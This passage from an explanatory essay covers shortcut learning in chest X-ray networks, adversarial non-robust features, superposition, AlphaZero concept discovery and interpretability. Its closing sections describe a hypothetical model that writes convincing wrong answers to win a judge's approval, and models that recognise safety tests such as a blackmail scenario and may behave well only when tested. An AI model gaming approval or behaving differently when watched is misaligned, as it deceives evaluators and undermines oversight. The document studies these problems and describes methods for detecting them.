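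Choosing the network with the smallest gap between groups at the original site is therefore an unreliable way to get one that performs equally well across groups at a new site. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group worked better on average. This makes encoding of the patient's group a useful warning sign, even though it doesn't prove that the network uses that information. Most of the evidence concerns age and sex, because only one of the five outside collections recorded race.

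To find out whether encoding causes the gaps, researchers have to change the encoding. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave a diagnostic network a second output that predicted an attribute such as age. During training, they used this output to strengthen or weaken the information about age in the shared features, then checked whether the gaps in errors grew or shrank.

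They first tried this on data where they controlled the link between age and effusion. In one training set, patients with effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, and in another the ages were about equal. They then compared networks from the two sets that encoded age equally well. Performance differed by 47 percent for every ten years of patient age in networks trained on the first set, but by only 1.6 percent in those trained on the second. Networks with the same information about age therefore had very unequal errors only if age was linked to effusion in their training data.

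The team then trained 125 networks to detect an enlarged heart in Stanford X-rays, varying how strongly the networks encoded race. Those that encoded race more strongly tended to have a larger gap in errors between Black and White patients (rank correlation 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so good diagnosis did not require the shortcut.

This is stronger evidence that the models use race than Yang's correlations, because the researchers controlled how strongly the network encoded race. However, weakening the information about race also weakens information about anything correlated with it. If Black patients are younger, a network that loses information about race may lose some about age as well. The experiment therefore shows that race or something closely linked to it affected the errors. Brown and colleagues add that their method detects a shortcut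 but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Cropping the picture

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the encoding of race by changing the images. They trained a diagnosis network on one frontal X-ray from each of 34,400 patients in Boston. Its frozen features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64 in Boston and 0.62 at Stanford, compared with Glocker's 0.78 and the 0.97 or more reached by Gichoya's networks, which were built to predict race. One reason may be that they randomly rotated and flipped the training images, since *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images in training makes race harder to detect.

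They then repeated the training with the X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, or with nearly everything outside the lungs blacked out. These are the results at Stanford, where none of the training images came from:

| X-rays | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
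| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping removed some of the information about race with almost no loss of accuracy, while blacking out removed more but made the diagnoses worse. In *Mask of Truth*, too, networks did better with a box around the lungs than with the exact outline, presumably because useful signs lie just outside the outline.

Sutariya and Petersen describe cropping as an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they mainly measured the encoding of race. Blacking out reduced this encoding the most but did not reduce the difference between races. On the Boston data, cropping lowered neither the AUC for race nor the difference between races.

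Even an AUC of 0.59 does not rule out a harmful shortcut. The disease score is a weighted sum of the features, so it cannot separate two racial groups better than the best layer trained to separate them. By the bell-curve conversion, an AUC of 0.59 limits the difference between the groups' average disease scores to about a third of a standard deviation. With a difference that large, a cut-off that gave 20 false alarms per 100 in one group could give about 30 per 100 in the other.

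### Locating a shortcut that people can't see

OSCAR, the method Achara and colleagues developed for finding hidden shortcuts, might show where in an X-ray a diagnostic network picks up race. Its main measure compares how the diagnostic network and a network that predicts race rank the regions of the image. It removes from both rankings whatever the ranking of a network trained on balanced data can explain, then correlates what is left. A high correlation suggests a shortcut.

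On chest X-rays, the team has tested this only for sex, using a shortcut they built into the training data. Almost all the women in their 10,000 training images had an effusion, and almost none of the men did. For one network design, the correlation was about 0.9, and it fell towards zero as the team added men with effusions and women without them.

The frozen-feature test barely distinguished the same networks, predicting sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the network with the planted shortcut and 0.91 from the balanced one. Deleting the direction in the features that encoded sex didn't help either, because the network performed just as before. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents tools for detecting shortcuts, mentions similar cases in which a bias remained after such a deletion. So if a network's answers stay the same after researchers delete its encoding of race, the network may still be using race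 through other features.

Giving less weight to the regions OSCAR flagged helped much more on photographs of faces than on chest X-rays. On faces, where the flagged regions included areas such as the lower face, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21 to 75 percent. On chest X-rays, where the flagged regions were scattered over the whole picture, accuracy for that group rose from 26 to 30 percent with one network design and fell slightly with the other. Race would probably be as difficult to correct for, since its cue also seems to be spread across the whole X-ray.

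### Which claims hold up

Diagnostic networks certainly encode race, but so do networks never trained on X-rays. Encoding race is therefore not enough reason to suspect a particular product. It is also well established that networks that use a single cut-off for all patients make different errors for different racial groups. Age and disease rates explain most of the difference for "no finding", the result that started the debate, but not for effusion, where the cause could be race, label quality or an unrecorded difference between patients.

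Only one task, detecting an enlarged heart in Stanford's X-rays, provides direct evidence that networks make these errors because they recognise race, and even there a close correlate of race could be responsible. The evidence doesn't establish that this happens in chest X-ray diagnosis in general. It also doesn't establish that these networks encode race but ignore it, because the tests that found no use of race could all have missed a modest effect.

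An experiment like Duffy's could settle the question for effusion. Researchers would train the same network on several sets of patients, matched for age and X-ray view, in which effusion was more common in Black patients, equally common in both groups, or less common in Black patients. They would then test every version on the same balanced set of patients. If the network missed more effusions in Black patients only when effusion was less common among them in the training data, it would be using race or a proxy for it.

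## Image labels from patterns people cannot perceive

In the medical cases, researchers have to work out whether an image contains a real pattern that people can't see. With ordinary photographs, they can build a set of training images in which only such patterns predict the label. If a network trained on these images recognises normal photographs, the patterns must carry real information about what the photographs show.

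The method depends on adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to change a classifier's output. The philosopher Cameron Buckner retells the best-known case in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). A network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after researchers added a faint pattern. Other networks trained on different images often gave an altered picture the same wrong label, which is hard to explain if, as many researchers first thought, such errors came from noise that each network had memorised during training.

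### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations work because they change patterns that really do help to classify photographs. They define a feature as any rule f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. The label y is +1 for one category, say dogs, and −1 for the other, say cats. A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats:

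E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging permitted change, δ, to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small changes that leave the image looking the same to people can make the feature unreliable.

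An invented example shows how a feature can be useful, fragile and invisible at once. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1 and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A feature adds them up, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, so its own standard deviation is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11. If dogs and cats differ by only 0.002 in each number, the differences add up to about 6. By the bell-curve conversion, that gives an AUC of 0.65, although nobody could see a difference of 0.002. But changing each number by 0.01, which is still very hard to see, moves the feature by 31, enough to give almost any dog the score of a cat.

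Two photographs that look identical to people can therefore have opposite values of this feature, so people can't be using it.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in photographs of trucks and frogs by breaking the images down into simple patterns. The fine-grained patterns were more fragile than the coarse ones but also less useful, and none was clearly both fragile and useful. But Goh could construct a feature with both properties by adding up many fragile patterns that were each of little use alone.

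### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas's team tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, including dogs, frogs and trucks. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the normal photographs.
2. Choose a new category for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that category.
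3. Label the altered photograph with the new category, so that people see, for example, a dog labelled "frog".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these photographs alone, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the team chose the new categories at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog to the frog category. They also repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The table gives the accuracy on normal photographs.

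| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version is the more impressive result, because every feature people can see in its training photographs is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible features would label a normal photograph of a dog "frog" and get almost nothing right. The 43.7 percent must therefore come from the alterations, which can help with normal photographs only if photographs of real frogs share something with the faint pattern that made the first network output "frog". If the pattern were just noise the first network had memorised, learning it would not have helped with new photographs.

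The hypothesis also explains why one altered picture can fool many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. Adversarial examples made to fool the first network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these photographs, as one would expect if the networks all pick up similar hidden patterns.

Networks can use patterns of this kind even if nobody has altered the images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, mention networks that learned to classify photographs from the finest detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. Similarly, networks could still predict race from chest X-rays after filtering had left nothing radiologists could recognise.

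### Three objections

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the study in August 2019. Several commentators had repeated parts of it. They mostly confirmed the results but questioned what the results showed.

The alterations might have contained faint traces of visible features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that a permitted change can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature initially averages 0 among photographs labelled "cat". After the alteration it averages 0.1, and a network that learns from this trace will do well on real cats, where the feature is ten times as strong. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on only ten robust features of the randomly relabelled photographs, and it classified 23.5 percent of normal photographs correctly. Hidden patterns therefore do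 not account for all of the 63.3 percent. Under the fixed rule, however, a dog labelled "cat" only moves from −1 to −0.9, so a network that learns from this feature still learns the wrong answer. Goh's classifier scored 6.8 percent there, worse than guessing, which makes the 43.7 percent stronger evidence that networks learn from hidden patterns.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered photographs. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training photographs. A new network trained only on the 18,768 photographs the first had mislabelled, with those wrong labels, still classified 49.7 percent of normal photographs correctly. The wrong labels contain information about how the first network decides. In the replies, Ilyas's team gives the example of a network that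 associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network can learn this association from the horse and use it to recognise real frogs.

A network can learn from labels that look wrong by using visible cues such as green backgrounds, so this learning doesn't in itself show that a cue is hidden. Ilyas's conclusion also depends on the alterations being too small to see. Wallace trained a network only on pictures of clothes that a digit-reading network had labelled, and it read handwritten digits with 91 percent accuracy. This raises the possibility that any images would work if a trained network labelled them.

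Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, supplied evidence against that possibility while making a different objection. Nakkiran altered photographs so that they fooled one network almost every time but fooled a freshly trained network of the same design only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary adversarial examples. A second network trained on these photographs under the fixed rule classified only 2.5 percent of normal photographs correctly. It gave 75.9 percent of them the shifted label, having learned the visible rule instead. These training labels also came from a trained network's answers, but Nakkiran's alterations contained nothing useful, so such labels aren't enough to teach a network to classify normal photographs unless the alterations also contain something useful.

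Some adversarial examples are therefore defects of a particular network. Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white images, a task with no fragile features to exploit. Because 10 percent of the training labels were wrong and the network had memorised them, a tiny change could reverse its answer on almost every test image. So an invisible change that makes a medical network misclassify an image doesn't show that the network relies on a real hidden cue.

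Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment also gave a less clear-cut result than Ilyas's. With one way of limiting the size of the alterations, the second network gave 33.2 percent of normal photographs the correct label and 27.3 percent the shifted one. With another, it gave 23.7 percent the correct label and 40.4 percent the shifted one. Both shares of correct labels are well above guessing, but in the second case the visible rule influenced the network more than the hidden patterns did.

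Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are defects and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing these defects would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile patterns that help them classify photographs.

### Buckner's third possibility

Much of the debate treated the hidden patterns as either noise or real properties of the photographs. Buckner argues that some may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and someone unfamiliar with the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed. Once people understand the effect, they can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

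*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a longer preprint by Buckner (2020), gives more examples. A lens flare in a photograph shows the light's position and strength, but its appearance also depends on the lens. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras, in which a jagged blind spot spreads across the field of vision, only when cycling through a particular forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura perfectly indicated that he was in that forest on a sunny day, though it was not part of the forest. A network's many layers of processing might produce similar patterns in response to a photograph.

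Whether an artefact is acceptable depends on how it is used. When a computer approximates a sudden jump with smooth waves, the result overshoots at the jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot can help separate the phases of the beat, but a doctor who set a pacemaker by the height of the overshoot could make a serious mistake.

Buckner also warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, one more than most people, and see real contrasts in each other's feathers that we miss.

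The idea complicates the choice between discovery and shortcut, which depends mainly on where the predictive information comes from. An artefact can predict something only if it depends on a real difference in the input, as Buckner's aura depended on the light in the forest. Suppose a network's response to retinal photographs were an artefact of its processing but still distinguished men from women in every clinic. The photographs would have to differ between the sexes, and this would be a discovery if the difference came from the eye but a shortcut if it came from eyelashes. Either way, a picture of the network's response might not look like the difference itself, just as the forest contained no jagged blind spot. Delavari's team was therefore right to treat its generated retinas as a source of ideas and to measure real eyes afterwards.

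### Telling artefacts from real patterns

Accuracy on past data isn't enough to determine which patterns deserve trust. Buckner traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors after that date.

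Ilyas's definition has a related weakness. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Buckner compares such mixtures to grue. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every set of images has features that it counts as non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition needs work but reply that such mixtures can't explain their experiment. If the features were mixtures, the alterations would change only the useless part, so the useful part would still teach the wrong label and the second network would fail on normal photographs.

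Buckner's preprint proposes intervention as one test for artefacts. If researchers could change a supposed cue in the body and the predicted outcome changed too, the cue would be unlikely to be an artefact. By contrast, medicine that stopped the aura would change nothing about the forest. The published article recommends triangulation, asking the same question with very different methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one method.

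### Do the patterns help under other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out such a triangulation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used Ilyas's methods to make versions of two photograph collections that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was supervised training, which Ilyas had used, where the network is given the correct labels. The other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from the pictures alone. In contrastive training it learns to match altered copies of the same picture, in masked training it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion training it removes added noise.

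Li's team then ran the frozen-feature test on each network, using the photograph's category as the target instead of race. The table gives the results for three of the four methods on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A value of 1 would mean the network did as well as one trained on the full photographs.

| Kind of training | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
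| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The non-robust features were fairly useful in supervised training and nearly useless in the other two kinds of training. The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10, but the worst of the four results there was still 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

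This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of usefulness. A network that fills in missing patches mainly needs shapes and colours, so it loses little by ignoring a faint but real pattern. A slight difference in choroid tint between men and women could fail the same test. If a pattern fails, a network needs labels to pick it out, but the pattern may still be in the photograph. A pass would be more informative, because the pattern would then be unlikely to be an artefact of one kind of training.

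Li's team also compares non-robust features to meaningless marks that someone plants in training images and that a network can learn to associate with a label. The comparison is imperfect because Ilyas tested the second network on normal photographs, which had no planted marks.

Their results on transfer matter more for the medical cases. Adversarial examples made for one supervised network fooled supervised networks of other designs, but rarely fooled networks trained in another way, even those of the same design. Comparing several standard designs is therefore a weak test for artefacts. The German retinal study found similar AUCs for sex with seven networks, but if all seven learned from labels, they could share an artefact. Delavari's study gives better evidence on this point because people in it learned to tell men's retinas from women's, and human vision works very differently from these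 networks.

### Explanations by superposition

Researchers have more recently studied how networks store features. If a layer of a network has 512 numbers, it can hold at most 512 features that are completely independent of each other. But most features are absent from most pictures, so a network can store more of them by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates others.

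On normal pictures, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An alteration can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, and the alteration raises each by 0.05, "frog" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, although each of the 100 features has changed only slightly.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested this in tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. They controlled how much the features overlapped by varying how often each one occurred. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist adversarial examples reduced the overlap.

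In ResNet18, the network design from the knee X-ray studies, Gorton and Lewis could test whether training a network to resist adversarial examples changes its superposition, but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18. They used a second network to break down ResNet18's activity into separate features. This worked better for versions trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary version, a strong type of adversarial example activated 2.8 times as many features as normal pictures. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one, but they can't say how much it contributes in real networks.

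Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to predict which change to an input would be most effective at fooling them. A standard search found changes that pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. As the overlaps in two networks became more alike, the share of adversarial examples that fooled both rose from 5 to 98 percent. Image classifiers in which the team had forced features to overlap also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability, and as an addition to earlier explanations.

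The transfer result weakens one of Ilyas's arguments. If several networks misclassify the same altered picture, they may all have learned the same hidden pattern from the photographs, or they may have packed ordinary features together in similar ways because they trained on similar data. In the second case, the pattern would be an artefact in Buckner's sense, and superposition would be the kind of theory Buckner asked for to explain its origin.

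### What remains in dispute

Superposition explains well why networks make these errors, but less well why the second network in Ilyas's experiment recognised normal photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not repeat the experiment to test this. Even if they are right, normal photographs of frogs must share something with the alterations. It could be a faint pattern typical of frogs but invisible to people, as Ilyas and colleagues believe, or a mixture of ordinary features that people would recognise if they saw each one clearly.

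The evidence doesn't yet show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could repeat the mislabelled training with networks that differ in how much their features overlap but classify normal photographs equally well. If the second network's accuracy fell towards 10 percent as the overlap in the first decreased, the useful pattern would probably be a product of superposition. If the accuracy didn't fall, the pattern would more likely be in the photographs.

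## Chess concepts that grandmasters did not know

A grandmaster sees every piece on the board but may miss that a certain arrangement of them favours a certain plan. This differs from photographs and X-rays, where a cue can stay hidden because it is too faint or too spread out for the eye.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates how the game will end and the probability of each possible move. A search procedure then uses these estimates to decide which sequences of moves to explore. The result is one preferred line of play and many rejected ones, with no explanation of the choice.

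No person plays well enough to grade AlphaZero's moves reliably. But the rules of chess determine who has won, so game results can measure AlphaZero's overall strength without relying on anyone's opinion.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, decoded many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

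### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers. Layer 19, one of the two layers the team searched, produces 16,384 numbers. A concept vector gives each number a weight, and most weights are zero. The weighted sum is a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

The team had no labels to tell it which positions contained an unknown concept, so it used AlphaZero's own preferences:

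1. Take a position from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program choose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61 percent.
2. Record the network's numbers after each move of the line that the search prefers, and do the same for lines it rejects.
3. Find the smallest set of weights that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step.

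In symbols, with v for the weights and z⁺ and z⁻ for the network's numbers in the preferred and rejected lines, the computer minimises

Σᵢ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The score has to be higher by some margin, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy every comparison. The team reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. It also left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

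Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. One position gives far fewer comparisons than there are weights to adjust, so the computer can usually find weights that fit, even if they describe nothing beyond that position. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to describe only a single position or to represent ideas that players already knew.

### Filtering for teachable and new

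To test whether a vector was meaningful in other positions, the team collected more positions in which the preferred line scored higher on the vector than a rejected line. They then took a weaker version of AlphaZero from partway through training, which chose the same move as the later version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on others.

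Students trained on a concept's positions improved much faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

However, these students also improved more on random positions than the students that had trained on random positions. The selected positions may therefore be good teaching material in general, and part of the improvement may have little to do with the concept.

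The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and, for each set, extracted the main directions in which the network's activations varied. It then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions. A vector passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions the team used. This filter removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 vectors.

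The team counts a vector as novel if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. As evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, the team reports that the numbers in layer 19 varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, although the positions were about equally varied (728 and 730). But the network had trained only on AlphaZero's games, so it may represent positions from such games in finer detail. An idea could also be rare in grandmasters' games because opponents prevent it, even if every grandmaster knows it.

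### Testing the grandmasters

All four participants held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, and nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept each puzzle belonged to.

In the first phase, the grandmasters looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random.

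| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defences. In AlphaZero's main line, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

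Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. A comment on another puzzle for the same concept describes a key pawn advance as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The team reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical uncertainty of an average) of 0.12. That error looks too low, because by the usual formula no set of whole-number changes that fits these results gives one below 0.32. At best, the gain would then have a p-value of about 0.02, and this treats the 13 concepts as independent although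 only four people produced the scores.

The study also had no control group. The third phase may have contained easier puzzles by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned from the second phase that the answers tend to be strange and looked for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players at this level are less likely to be influenced in this way because they routinely search for hidden ideas.

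Schut and colleagues tested for such a general effect in the student networks by training some of them on random positions. An equivalent test for people would give some players AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles that involve other concepts. If those players improved just as much, the gain would come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

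### Better moves, or only AlphaZero's moves?

The study counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a grandmaster who had learned to copy its mistake would have got a point, while one who found the best move would not. Some positions also have two equally good moves, and only the one AlphaZero chose would have counted.

Game results are good outside evidence that AlphaZero's moves are better on average, and they can be counted without understanding the moves. AlphaZero plays chess at a superhuman level, and Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design, still competes at the highest level of computer chess.

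But AlphaZero can play well on average and still pick a bad move, and the team deliberately chose difficult positions. When two versions of AlphaZero disagree, either one is wrong or their moves are about equally good. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also notes that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial changes, as were the image classifiers that mistook a panda for a gibbon. The main text of the published article reports no check of the puzzle moves by another engine. The grandmasters praised many of the ideas, but they had already seen AlphaZero's analysis.

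The check would be simple, because the team published all the puzzles. Strong engines could play many games from each position, half starting with AlphaZero's move and half with the grandmaster's. If half the games ended in draws, detecting a difference of five percentage points in the average score would take about 400 games with each move. Comparing the moves chosen by several unrelated engines would be quicker, but the engines could all misjudge a position in the same way.

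### What people can and cannot confirm by learning

The grandmasters were scored against AlphaZero's moves, so their improvement suggests that they learned something about how it chooses moves, but not that those moves are best. In the retinal lesson, by contrast, the correct answers came from patients' records, but people may not have learned the model's cue.

If people can be taught a pattern and apply it to positions they have never seen, the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of the network. A stronger test would score the same answers separately against AlphaZero's choice and against the results of games played from the position.

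The five concepts on which scores didn't rise may have been meaningless vectors. They may also have been sound ideas that take more than four examples to learn, or that work only for a player who can calculate as far ahead as a computer. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could ever acquire, because its filters also discarded anything that a weaker network could not learn.

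AlphaZero's overall strength can't be a shortcut, because winning games is the task. The individual concepts are promising candidates for discoveries, but someone still needs to confirm the moves independently.

### Results that nobody has to understand

Mathematics offers an even stricter check than chess. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

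Nobody could have read all this by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended on only three standard axioms. The communities could be certain that the proof was correct before they knew why it worked, and they ended their statement by looking forward to explanations of its new ideas.

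A computer can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but people still had to decide whether that statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already examined the statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Without their review, the checkers might have certified a valid proof of something else.

The patterns Claude used to find the proof don't affect its correctness, because the check covers every step of the finished proof. Winning chess games is weaker evidence because it tests a program's play as a whole, not each move. Similarly, researchers can check a retinal risk score against later heart attacks, but only on average across patients.

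### When a person supplies the label

Often there is no such check, and the label is a person's opinion. A model's output can then differ from that opinion because the model has detected something the person missed. A model can also get the person's approval by exploiting their mistakes, and the approval rate may not distinguish these cases.

Suppose a judge normally approves 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Model A answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. Model B answers only 70 correctly, but it has learned to phrase its wrong answers so convincingly that the judge approves 70 percent of them.

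| | Correct answers | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| Model B | 70 | 63 | 21 | 84 |

Training on approval would reward the two models equally. Asking the judge to recheck the disputed answers may not help, because the judge would miss the same things again. In chess, researchers could play the position out. In the knee study, Pierson's team used the patients' own pain scores as labels, so its network's predictions could differ from the radiologists' grades and still be right.

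AI companies face this problem when they test whether a model is safe. Researchers put the model in an invented situation, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer, and judge its behaviour. Recent Claude models sometimes write that the situation looks like a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the researchers would wrongly label it safe. The model may be detecting the test from a cue that the researchers can't see.

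Researchers often look for such problems in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic expects this to become less reliable as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

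### Turning internal activity into text

One response is to translate the model's internal numbers into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes a list of numbers from inside the original model, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, and the reconstructions eventually capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the numbers.

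This goal does not require the description to be true. Training could lead two copies of the same model to use a text that restores the numbers well but misleads a human reader. The team reduced this risk by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising changes in style. This kept the descriptions readable but could not guarantee that they were accurate.

The better evidence comes from cases the researchers could confirm in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating faint and misleading hints as signs that the user's first language was Russian, which is a shortcut in the sense used for images. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers untranslated.

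In another test, the model had to complete a rhyme, and the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned the edited text back into numbers and used these to alter the model's internal activity. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, so the information in the description had some influence on the answer.

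Descriptions of what a model has recognised but not written are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of destructive behaviour, descriptions suggested the model was aware of being tested in 16 percent of cases, although it never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of programming problems and below 1 percent in real conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, as they should if the method works.

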